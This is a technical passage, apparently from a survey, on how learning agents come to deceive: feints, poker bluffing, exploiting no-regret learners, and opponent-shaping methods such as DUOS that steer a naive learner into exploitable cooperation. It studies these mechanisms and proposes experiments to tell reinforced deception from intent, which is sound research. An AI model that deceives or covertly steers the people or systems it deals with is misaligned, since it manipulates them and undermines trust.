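Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, also attribute a belief to simple learners. They study opponents that react only to how often a player has used each action, and treat these opponents as believing that past play predicts future play. A player deceives such an opponent by leading it to expect one pattern of play and then playing differently.

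By this standard, randomising is not deceptive in itself. An evader that openly picks each door half the time makes the pursuer guess wrong half the time, but the pursuer knows the correct odds. Ahmadi and colleagues call this "unpredictability", and they apply the same reasoning to bluffing in poker when the player follows a fixed, publicly known strategy.

Fallis and Lewis would judge the poker case differently. Suppose a player bets heavily on strong hands and occasionally on weak ones, and the opponent knows exactly how often. A heavy bet on a weak hand still makes a strong hand seem more likely than before, so it moves the opponent further from the truth about the cards, even though the opponent is right about the player's strategy. The evader's random choice of door has no such effect, because the pursuer's odds stay the same.

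### How reward reinforces a feint

Suppose the evader first steps left or right, and then both players choose a door at the same time. The evader earns 1 if they choose different doors. Let $f$ be the probability that the pursuer picks the door the evader stepped towards, and $p$ the probability that the evader crosses to the other door. The evader's expected reward is

$$fp + (1-f)(1-p)$$

and its slope with respect to $p$ is $2f-1$. If the pursuer follows the step 90% of the time, the slope is 0.8, so a policy-gradient learner crosses more often. A Q-learner's estimates for the final move approach 0.9 for crossing and 0.1 for not crossing. Neither update refers to the pursuer's beliefs, but crossing earns more only because the pursuer misreads the step. The feint is therefore functional deception.

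If the pursuer follows the step less than half the time, the slope is negative. The evader then learns to take the door it stepped towards, which misleads a pursuer that expects feints. *When Less is More* (2025) describes a game with the same feature, in which a sender sees a coin toss and earns a reward only if the receiver guesses wrong. A true report that the receiver disbelieves therefore earns the same reward as a lie that the receiver believes.

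Reward-driven deception may not last if the other agent also learns. Once the evader crosses more than half the time, the pursuer does better by running to the opposite door. The game is in effect matching pennies, and at equilibrium the pursuer can infer nothing from the evader's first step.

A deceptive signal can also stop misleading even if the receiver never changes its response. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species with equal numbers of terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. The females have only two signals, "terrestrial" and "other", and males respond to "other" as if the female were aquatic. An amphibious female earns 2 if she sends "other" and 5 if a male takes her for terrestrial, so the "terrestrial" signal spreads among amphibious females. When they send it 2/7 of the time, a male that receives it should lower his probability that the sender is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9,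 so an amphibious female who sends it misleads him. When they send it every time, it means "terrestrial or amphibious" and no longer misleads.

This case also shows that Skyrms's definition is too narrow. An amphibious female would have received 10 if the male had known her type, so by Skyrms's measure she doesn't benefit from the signal, even though the signal spreads because sending it increases her payoff.

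Fallis and Lewis at first drew a similar conclusion about a predatory firefly that copies another species' mating signal to lure and eat the males. They reasoned that once mimicry is established, the signal truthfully indicates that either a mate or a mimic is nearby. *Animal deception and the content of signals* later proposed a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead the males.

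According to *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Floreano and colleagues found in 2007 that teams of robots competing for food also came to mislead their competitors spontaneously.

### How far credit reaches

A reward can reinforce a misleading move only if the learning rule connects the two. A basic policy-gradient update after an episode of $H$ rounds is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{t=1}^{H} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H-t}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

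Here $\theta$ are the adjustable numbers in the policy. The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward from that action to the end of the episode. The feint's $G_t$ includes the reward from the pursuer's mistake because the mistake follows the feint within the same episode.

A simplified version of a game from Ahmadi and colleagues shows why the horizon matters. The player's payoff is listed first.

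| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Strike** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |

The opponent chooses whichever action would have earned the most against the player's past moves, and plays Left in a tie. Striking always earns the player more in the current round, but a player that always strikes faces Left and earns 1 per round. If the player alternates between waiting and striking, each wait leads the opponent to play Right just before the next strike, and the player averages 5 per round. A learner credited only with the current round's reward gets no signal that favours waiting. If later rewards count, alternating has a higher discounted return than always striking at any discount factor above 1/9.

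Q-learning also needs the next state to reflect what the action achieved, because it credits later rewards only through that state's estimated value. If the learner's state leaves out the history of play, waiting and striking lead to the same state. Striking then has an estimated value at least 1 higher than waiting at every discount factor. A policy-gradient learner doesn't have this problem, because it adds up the rewards it actually received.

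Suppose the opponent updates its policy only between episodes. A player might do something in one episode that teaches the opponent a bad habit, and profit from the habit in the next. $G_t$ stops at the end of the episode, so it excludes that profit, and the update contains no direct signal for changing what the opponent will learn, however high the discount factor. In an unbroken run, delayed rewards do count, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ a profit 100 rounds away has a weight of less than 0.00003, too small to detect above ordinary noise.

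A learner can benefit from a change in its opponent's behaviour without having been reinforced for causing it. In the earlier run of matching pennies, player 2 seemed to lure player 1 into showing tails. This fails the reinforcement test because the updates credited player 2's tails only with the payoff from the same round, when player 1 still favoured heads.

The limit depends on what the training process rewards. Opponent-shaping methods credit a learner for its effect on what others learn. A developer who trains many agents and keeps those with the highest total reward also selects for effects that build up across episodes, even if each agent's own updates ignore them.

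### Experiments that separate the cases

To find out why an evader steps left before going right, a researcher can retrain it without a pursuer and reward it for getting through a door quickly. If the step was a way round an obstacle, the evader should learn it again. If it was a feint, the evader should learn to go right immediately, since the step now only wastes time. Removing the pursuer without retraining is less informative, because a frozen policy can't unlearn the feint and the evader may keep making it.

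A more precise experiment keeps the pursuer in view but makes its choice of door independent of the evader's step. Everything else stays the same, so if the feint disappears during retraining, the pursuer's reaction must have reinforced it.

Sahbane and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the war game. In ordinary training, the sender learned to defend even when it was weak. When they removed the sender's influence on the target's decision during training, the sender learned to retreat when weak. This is good evidence that the target's response had reinforced the bluff, though the game has only one step and the target's policy was fixed. In their other game, the sender could earn rewards only by influencing the target, so removing that influence left it with nothing to learn. The experiment therefore works only if the learner has some other source of reward.

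To test whether a feint is intentional, a researcher can freeze the evader's policy and change what the pursuer is able to know. For example, a screen might block the pursuer's view of the first step while the evader can see both the screen and the pursuer. A reinforced habit triggered by the pursuer's distance would continue, but an evader that represents the pursuer's beliefs should skip a feint that the pursuer can't see. Retraining can't distinguish these cases, because a habit and a deliberate attempt to create a false belief should both disappear once they no longer increase reward.

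One such result wouldn't settle the question. If there were screens in training, reward alone could have taught the evader not to feint near them, and if there were none, the evader might not understand what a screen does. The evidence would be stronger if the evader also stopped feinting when the pursuer faced the other way or had already seen the evader's route, provided none of these situations had come up in training.

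## Can one player mislead another by the way it plays?

An evader's feint misleads a pursuer within a few moves. A player can also mislead a learning opponent over hundreds of rounds, by building up a record of play that leads the opponent to the wrong conclusion. How much the player gains from this depends on how the opponent learns. Against some learners, it gains no more than it could by announcing its strategy.

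### The learner's history as a state

Ahmadi and colleagues study learning opponents that react only to how many times the player has used each action. Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ be these counts. The opponent responds with $f(c)$, and the player's next action earns a payoff against that response and raises that action's count by one. If the player knows $f$, it faces an ordinary MDP whose state is the list of counts.

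Let $W(c)$ be the most the player can have earned by the time its counts are $c$, and let $e_i$ stand for one use of action $i$. Then

$$W(c) = \max_i \Big[\, W(c - e_i) + u_1\big(a_i, f(c - e_i)\big) \Big]$$

A computer can fill in this table from small counts to large ones and use it to find the best sequence of actions. For 100 rounds, the table has 5,151 entries with two actions and about 47 trillion with ten.

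For many learners, an even shorter summary is enough. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, consider learners that favour whichever action would have earned the most so far. To predict such a learner, the player needs only the total that each of the learner's actions would have earned. Only the differences between these totals matter, so two numbers describe the state of a learner with three actions. The player changes this state with every action it takes.

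### Alternating against a best-in-hindsight learner

This version of matching pennies comes from Ahmadi and colleagues, with the labels changed. The player picks A or B, and the learner either guesses which or passes for a tiny payment. The player's payoff is listed first.

| | Guess A | Guess B | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0.001 |
| **B** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0.001 |

The learner takes the action that would have earned the most against all the player's past moves, choosing the leftmost if there is a tie. Suppose the player alternates between B and A for 100 rounds.

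| Round | Totals so far for Guess A, Guess B, Pass | Learner's action | Player's action | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Guess A | B | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0.001 | Guess B | A | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.002 | Pass | B | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 0.003 | Guess B | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0.004 | Pass | B | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat. Each time the player plays B, the record tips towards B, so the learner guesses B next and the player switches to A. The player earns 51 over 100 rounds, about 1/2 per round.

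No other sequence does better. When one action is ahead in the record, the learner guesses it. The player then wins 1 by playing the other action, which shrinks the lead by one, or loses 1 by extending the lead. The player can build a lead without a loss only when the record is tied, which happens at most every other round.

A player that announces its strategy earns nothing in this game. If it announces that it will toss a fair coin, the learner passes. If the player announces a noticeably uneven mix, the learner guesses the more likely action and the player loses on average.

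The learner loses about 1/2 per round, although it would have lost nothing by always passing. Its average regret is therefore about 1/2, so it is not a no-regret learner. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that every deterministic learner has the same weakness in the worst case. An adversary who can predict the learner's action gives that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing, while some fixed action would have earned at least 1/2 per round. If the learner instead adds a random head start to each action's total, and draws new head starts every round when the opponent adapts, its average regret goes to zero.

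### The deception bonus

Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as what the best sequence of actions earns beyond the best openly announced strategy. If $V$ is the Stackelberg value and $b_t$ is the learner's response to the player's earlier actions, the bonus over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(a_t, b_t) \;-\; T\,V$$

In the guessing game, $V$ is 0 and the bonus is 51 over 100 rounds. The bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as long as the payment for passing is small enough in longer games that its total stays below 1.

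The bonus is zero if the learner has a strictly dominant action, meaning one that is its best choice whatever the player does. No record of play can then change the learner's behaviour.

Even when a player does influence the learner, it may earn no more by luring it than by committing openly to a strategy. In the earlier game of waiting and striking, a player that alternates averages 5 per round, but one that openly committed to striking half the time would also average 5. This commitment would make the opponent indifferent between its actions, and the Stackelberg value is calculated by assuming that the opponent then chooses the action that is best for the player.

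A player can gain an arbitrarily large amount by misleading a learner just once. Suppose the guessing game has a third action that gives the player a huge payoff, at the learner's expense, if the learner passes. The player plays B, then A, and then uses the third action in the third round, when the learner passes. The learner will not pass again, but it has already taken the loss. If the player had announced that it would play the third action with more than a negligible probability, the learner would not have passed at all.

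Some tricks take much longer to set up. Ahmadi and colleagues describe games in which the player earns something only when the totals for nearly all the learner's actions cancel exactly. These totals move in steps whose sizes are different prime numbers, and the player earns nothing by repeating a short pattern of moves. With steps of 11, 13, 17 and 19, the player needs 12,900 rounds of preparation before the learner will make the one move that rewards the player.

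This bookkeeping can make the best sequence hard to find. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against a best-in-hindsight learner, it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the best total, even in zero-sum games. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result concerns games with many actions, but with only two or three, filling in the table of counts is quick.

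A learner that remembers only the last $m$ rounds is easier to exploit, because the player can divide the game into blocks of $m$ rounds and spend every other block preparing for the next. If no payoff is negative, either the odd or the even blocks contain at least half of the best possible total, so this approach guarantees at least that much.

### What no-regret learners concede

Deng and colleagues show that a player facing a learner whose average regret goes to zero can earn arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round. This holds as long as the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

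The player uses its Stackelberg strategy in every round, with a small adjustment. The auditor, for example, does best by committing to audit a quarter of the time. At that rate the supplier is indifferent between complying and cheating, so a learning supplier might do either. If the auditor audits 26% of the time instead, each act of cheating earns the supplier 0.04 less on average than complying would. A supplier whose total regret is 1,000 after a million rounds can therefore have cheated at most about 25,000 times. In the other rounds the auditor averages about 3.74, close to the Stackelberg value of 3.75, without announcing its strategy.

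In a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the Stackelberg value is also the most the player can get. The learner earns nearly as much as its best fixed action would have earned against the player's overall mix of moves. The player gets the rest, which can't exceed the minimax value, and in these games the minimax value equals the Stackelberg value.

The payoffs in the guessing game add up to almost zero, so the whole bonus comes from the learner's regret, and a no-regret learner would reduce it to almost nothing per round. Ahmadi and colleagues calculated the bonus against a best-in-hindsight learner in games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, averaging over 500 games for each setting. The bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where it was consistently low. They suggest that deception benefits the deceiver most when interests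 are opposed. That holds for this learner, but against no-regret learners the average bonus per round vanishes in zero-sum games and can persist only in general-sum games.

### Swap regret

Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. It asks whether the learner could have done better by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it used it:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_2(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u_2(a_t, b_t)\big]$$

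Here $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each of the learner's actions. Ordinary regret is the special case in which every action has the same replacement. If every player's average swap regret goes to zero, their record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, not just a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues prove that a player facing a learner with no swap regret can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner chose $b$, the player used its own actions in certain proportions. If another action were clearly a better reply to those proportions, the learner would have swap regret. So $b$ must be nearly a best response to them, and the player can't have averaged much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same is true for every action the learner chose, so it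 is true for the whole game.

The ceiling also holds for any no-regret learner with only two actions. Such a learner has three possible swaps: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging the actions is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so if neither of those would have helped, the exchange wouldn't have either.

### Exceeding the Stackelberg value

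A learner with three actions can have no regret and still be open to manipulation. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of the best action. Hedge and several other standard no-regret rules are mean-based. In their example, the learner chooses the column, and a small number $\varepsilon$ makes Left slightly better for it when the player plays Top.

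| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player would like to combine Bottom with Right, which gives it a payoff of 2. If it announces that it will play Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner chooses Mid and the player loses 2. At 1/2 or below, no column gives the player a positive average payoff. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

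Now let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and suppose the player uses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, the learner always takes the action with the highest total and chooses Right over Mid when they tie.

| Rounds | Player | Learner | Totals at the end for Left, Mid, Right | Player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
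| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but its total is so low after the first half that it needs 500 rounds to catch up. The player stops just as Mid catches up, and averages 0.9 per round. This average approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A learner such as Hedge shifts its probabilities gradually, which reduces the player's total by a fraction that goes to zero as the game gets longer. The player doesn't have to observe the learner's actions, because the same schedule works against every mean-based learner.

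By the usual standard, the learner has no regret, because it earns 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. But Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it chose Right, so the learner's swap regret is 450.

Hartline explains why this trick fails against a learner with no swap regret. Such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it uses. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid immediately looks better, so it moves to Mid and the player starts losing 2 per round.

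A learner can obtain this protection by running one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each of its actions and combining their outputs. With three actions, the standard upper bound on swap regret is about 1.7 times the bound on ordinary regret. The player may also earn more than the Stackelberg value for a long time. Hartline gives a game in which the Stackelberg value is 0 and the player earns 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.01. Even when the learner's swap regret is down to 0.005 per round, the player can still earn 0.5 per round.

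In games with private information or several moves, even no swap regret isn't enough, and Hartline cites work on stronger conditions. He also describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can extract all the surplus of a buyer who learns how to bid with a mean-based algorithm, whereas an openly announced price would leave the buyer some.

Nobody knows how to calculate the best schedule against a mean-based learner in general. Deng and colleagues reduce the problem to finding the best path through the space of the learner's totals. They conjecture that this path needs no more straight segments than the learner has actions, though it may have to repeat those segments. They leave open whether a computer can always find the best path.

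### Learners that take the opponent's learning into account

In all these cases, a researcher who knew the learner's rule worked out how to exploit it, so they don't show whether a reinforcement learner would find such a strategy by itself. Ordinary policy-gradient updates contain no signal for changing what an opponent learns between episodes, but opponent-shaping methods add one.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trace these methods to one that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. The player assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step of size $\eta$, and adds a term for how its own policy will affect that step. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ as the parameters of the two policies, the update is

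$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how player 1's reward depends on player 2's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how player 1's policy changes the direction in which player 2 learns. The product gives the direction in which player 1 can change its policy so that player 2's learning benefits player 1.

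In matching pennies, the added term for player 1 is $-16\eta x$, where $x$ is its probability of heads minus one half. This term pulls player 1 back towards one half, because player 2 will learn to exploit any bias. If both players use LOLA with $\delta = \eta = 0.05$, their squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 3.8% per step, whereas it grows by 4% for ordinary gradient learners. Anticipating another player's learning therefore needn't lead to exploitation.

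A player using LOLA must know the opponent's policy parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and it looks only one learning step ahead. With model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the player plans further ahead. M-FOS treats a whole match as one step in a larger game, where the player's action is the policy it will use in the next match. Because rewards from later matches count too, M-FOS can reinforce a policy that loses now but teaches the opponent behaviour that benefits the player later. According to Lee and colleagues, M-FOS doesn't need a model of the opponent's learning rule, but in small matrix games it still observes both players' policies.

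### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS learned to extort naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson had described such strategies in 2012. They showed that a player who remembers only the last round can impose a linear relation on the two players' long-run average payoffs $s_1$ and $s_2$, whatever the opponent does. An extortion strategy chooses the relation

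$$s_1 - P = \chi\,(s_2 - P)$$

where $P$ is the payoff from mutual defection and $\chi$ is greater than 1. Player 1's gain over mutual defection is then always $\chi$ times player 2's.

The running example has a very simple extortion strategy. Player 1 cooperates with probability 0.6 if player 2 cooperated in the last round, and defects otherwise. If player 2 cooperates in a share $c$ of all rounds, player 1 cooperates in a share $0.6c$. With the usual payoffs, each act of cooperation costs its author 1 and gives the other player 3. So

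$$s_1 = 1 - 0.6c + 3c = 1 + 2.4c, \qquad s_2 = 1 - c + 1.8c = 1 + 0.8c$$

and player 1's gain is three times player 2's. Player 2 still earns more the more it cooperates, so a learner that follows its own rewards moves towards full cooperation. It then earns 1.8 per round and player 1 earns 3.4.

This is unfair, but it doesn't involve deception. Player 1 could announce its policy, and player 2's best response would still be to cooperate. Player 1 also earns less than it could by openly committing to a different policy. If it cooperated just over a third of the time after player 2 cooperates, it could earn close to 3.67. No fixed policy can earn more than that against a best response, because player 2 can always get 1 by defecting.

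### A discovered update rule

Lee and colleagues trained a system that steers a learner without access to the learner's policy. In their method, Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping (DUOS), a small network plays the game and a second network changes the first one's policy after each match. The second network's only inputs are the player's own payoffs and experience, including how often the opponent cooperated after each outcome. The researchers trained it to maximise the player's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, so its training took into account how the opponents' learning affected that reward. In the basic version, 40% of training lifetimes were against naive gradient learners, 40% were against copies of itself, and the rest were against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

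They then held the update rule fixed and tested it in the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner that adapted faster than any in training. In this version of the game, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5. At first, both players cooperated in about half the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%.

DUOS profits from an opponent that keeps adjusting to a policy that DUOS then changes. Extortion can't explain this outcome, because a fixed extortion strategy must leave the opponent some reason to cooperate. At those rates, the naive learner earns only about 0.6 per round, while it could get 1 by always defecting.

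A test with a frozen policy supports this reading. Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with DUOS using its final policy throughout, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The high cooperation therefore depends on the sequence of policies, not only on the last one.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. Their training helps explain this. During self-play, each copy received credit for the average of both payoffs, which directly rewarded cooperation with a copy.

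In Coin Game, a small grid world where players collect coins, the DUOS rule became almost identical to an ordinary policy-gradient update and showed no sign of steering. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the rule's restricted form in that game, which could only rescale an ordinary update.

Steering can also fail when several players attempt it. In the game of Chicken, each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves, and both do worst if neither swerves. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, learned to drive straight, and DUOS didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit other players because they trained only against naive learners.

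### Exploiting exploration noise

A player can also mislead a learner about the effects of the learner's own actions. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, study learners that explore by adding random noise to their actions. Suppose player 1 wants to minimise a cost $J_1(x_1,x_2)$ that depends on both players' actions. In each round, it draws $\mu = +1$ or $-1$ at random, tries $x_1 + \delta\mu$ for a small $\delta$, and uses $J_1\mu/\delta$ to estimate the slope of its cost with respect to $x_1$. The estimate is correct on average, up to a small error, if player 2's behaviour is independent of $\mu$.

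Now suppose player 2 finds out $\mu$ before it acts and shifts its own action by $c\delta\mu$. Player 1's cost is then approximately

$$J_1 + \delta\mu\left(\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_1} + c\,\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial x_2}\right)$$

When player 1 multiplies this by $\mu/\delta$ and averages, it gets the whole expression in brackets. It treats a change that player 2 caused as an effect of its own action. Smaller exploratory steps don't remove this error, because $\delta$ cancels.

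Tang and colleagues simulate two players who divide demand between two shared resources, where each player's use raises the other's cost. Whenever player 1 tries using more of a resource, player 2 tends to use more of it too. Player 1 therefore overestimates the cost of its own demand and cuts back. Its total demand falls from about 2.67 to 1.92, while player 2's rises from 3.67 to 4.02. Player 2's cost falls by about 1.15, and player 1's rises by roughly 0.8.

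Player 2 doesn't need perfect information. It intercepted the noise in only 75% of rounds, and its readings were inexact. Missed readings weaken the effect proportionally but don't eliminate it. Player 2 gains only if each player's cost depends on what the other does. If player 2 makes $c$ too large, learning is no longer guaranteed to converge.

Tang and colleagues simulate three defences, each of which removes the link between the leaked signal and the noise player 1 uses. Player 1 can delay the signal by a round or, after the leak, either privately flip the sign of its noise half the time or draw new noise. In all three cases, play returned close to the ordinary equilibrium. Tang and colleagues leave a detailed study of defences to future work, so it isn't known how well these would work against an attacker that adapts.

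### Computed and learned steering

These cases give different results on the tests for functional deception.

| Behaviour | Misleads | Gains from the mistake | Reinforced for that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating in the guessing game | yes | yes | no, researchers computed it |
| Top, then Bottom, against a mean-based learner | yes | yes | no, researchers designed it |
| Copying leaked exploration noise | yes | yes | no, researchers set the response |
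| Learned extortion with a fixed policy | no | no | no, the reward comes from a correct response |
| DUOS against a naive learner | yes | yes | probably |

In the example with leaked noise, player 2 learns only its usual level of demand. Tang and colleagues chose the value of $c$ themselves, so reward didn't reinforce the copying.

An ordinary learner could find some of the computed strategies by trial and error. The best-in-hindsight learner follows a fixed rule, so in the guessing game, a Q-learner whose state recorded which action was ahead, and by how much, would face an almost ordinary MDP. It could learn to alternate because alternating earns more reward. Its moves would be the same as the computed ones, but learning them this way would make them functional deception.

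Ahmadi and colleagues describe an intermediate case where the player knows only that the opponent uses one of several learning rules. The player computes a good sequence of actions for each rule, tries the sequences, and increasingly uses those that bring more reward. It then chooses the deceptive one for its reward, although a planner produced the sequence. If a neutral action can clear the opponent's memory and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this approach achieves at least half of the best possible total payoff, minus a loss that becomes negligible in long games.

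DUOS is the best evidence here that steering can arise from training, since nobody specified how it should treat a naive learner. But Lee and colleagues chose an objective that rewards effects on an opponent's learning. The frozen replay shows that the changes in DUOS's policy produced the cooperation, but not why training favoured those changes. A more direct test, the one proposed for the feint, would be to retrain the update rule against opponents whose policies change in the same way but do not respond to DUOS, and see whether the pattern of changes disappears.

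## Why do learners with private information bluff or exaggerate?

In most of the games so far, every player could see the state, so one player could mislead another only about what it would do next. In poker, a player can also mislead its opponent about the cards it already holds. Poker is a game of partial observation, which means that each player receives an observation that depends on the state but may not identify it, and its policy can use only its own past observations and actions. A player's private type is a hidden fact about that player, fixed by chance at the start, such as a poker hand or a seller's costs.

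If a player always takes the action that best suits its type, an opponent that has learned its policy can work out the type from the action. The player may then do better by sometimes acting as another type would.

### Bluffing in three-card poker

Harold Kuhn published a very small game with bluffing in 1950. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 can check or bet another chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check, and the higher card wins the two chips. If player 2 bets instead, player 1 must fold or call.

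Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 bets. The pot now contains three chips, so player 2 risks 1 to win 3. Player 1 was equally likely to be dealt the jack or the king. If it bets the jack with probability $\beta_J$ and the king with probability $\beta_K$, calling earns player 2 more than folding by an average of

$$\tfrac12\,(3\beta_J - \beta_K)$$

If player 1 never bet the jack, the lowest card, player 2 would always fold the queen to a bet, and player 1's king would win only one chip from it. If player 1 bet the jack as often as the king, player 2 would always call with the queen, and the bluffs would lose. In equilibrium, player 1 bets the jack one third as often as the king ($\beta_J = \beta_K/3$), which makes player 2 indifferent between calling and folding the queen.

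Player 1 must also be indifferent about bluffing. With the jack, checking always costs it 1. If it bets instead, the king always calls, and the queen calls with some probability $c$. Compared with checking, the bluff gains

$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 3c)$$

on average, so in equilibrium the queen calls a third of the time.

Bluffing and checking with the jack therefore earn player 1 the same amount. Player 1 can play optimally without ever bluffing, as long as it never bets the king either. Player 2 has to bluff to play optimally. After a check, it should always bet the king and should bet the jack a third of the time, which gains it at least 1/18 of a chip per hand. If player 2 never bluffed, player 1 could safely fold the queen to every bet, and player 2 could guarantee no better than a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Bluffing therefore improves player 2's guaranteed result by 1/9 of a chip per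 hand, even against an opponent that knows exactly how often it bluffs.

### How regret minimisation finds the bluff

A learner can find these frequencies with counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and three co-authors introduced in 2007. The method divides the game into situations that a player can tell apart, such as holding the jack before anyone has acted. Three-card poker has twelve of these situations. For every action in each situation, the learner keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by always taking that action there. It weights each round by how likely chance and the opponent were to produce that situation. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

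Suppose player 1 always bets the king, and consider only two choices: whether player 1 bluffs by betting the jack, and whether player 2 calls with the queen. Both start at 50%. Player 2 calls often enough that bluffing earns 0.25 less than checking, while calling earns 0.25 more than folding. In the next round, player 1 stops bluffing and player 2 always calls. Player 1 now bets only the king, so calling earns 0.5 less than folding, and player 2 shifts towards folding. Once player 2 calls less than a third of the time, bluffing earns more than checking again. Player 1's total for betting the jack begins to rise, and when it becomes positive, player 1 bluffs again.

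The players' current policies keep chasing each other, as in matching pennies, while their average policies approach one third.

The learner keeps a total for betting with the jack, which rises when the opponent folds too many queens. The learner has no concept of bluffing and no model of what its opponent believes. The slope $\tfrac12(1-3c)$ has the same role here as the slope that reinforced the evader's feint.

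Learning can also produce bets that expert players don't use. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with aggressive "overbets", which weren't then part of top-level play.

### Stratego and after

In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game by playing against itself, using a form of regularisation that keeps policies from cycling. It ranked among the top three players on an online platform. Its developers described a game in which DeepNash chased a strong piece with a weak one, as though the weak piece were the stronger.

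More recent programs have achieved stronger results with less computing. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, which combines self-play with search during the game. It beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin and needed orders of magnitude less computing and data than earlier attempts. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses an even simpler method in a real-time strategy game with hidden information, training a neural network by ordinary policy gradient with a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

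A reward for winning can therefore be enough to produce superhuman play in games with hidden information. It's less clear how much of the advantage came from bluffing, because a win rate also reflects the program's other strengths.

### Separating and pooling

In games where one player has a private type and acts first, economists call that player the sender and the other the receiver. They classify equilibria by how much the sender's action, or signal, reveals. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. An equilibrium between these extremes is semi-separating.

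A signal can reveal a sender's type if it costs some types more than others. In Michael Spence's job-market model, suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe are skilled and 1 to everyone else. A diploma costs a skilled worker 0.5 and an unskilled worker 1.5. An unskilled worker who got a diploma to pass as skilled would net 0.5, less than the 1 they would earn without it. A skilled worker nets 1.5 with a diploma, so only skilled workers get one. If employers ignore diplomas, there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody gets one.

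David Kreps and Robert Wilson's reputation game comes closer to a bluff. An established firm either accommodates a rival or attacks it. A "crazy" firm always attacks, while a "sane" firm would rather accommodate than fight a rival that stays, but does best if an attack drives the rival out. Suppose three quarters of firms are sane, and a rival facing an attack gains 1 by staying against a sane firm and loses 1 by staying against a crazy one. The rival would stay after an attack if sane firms always attacked, but leave if they never did, because an attack would then prove the firm was crazy. In equilibrium, sane firms attack a third of the time, so half of all attacks come from sane firms and the rival is indifferent between staying and leaving.

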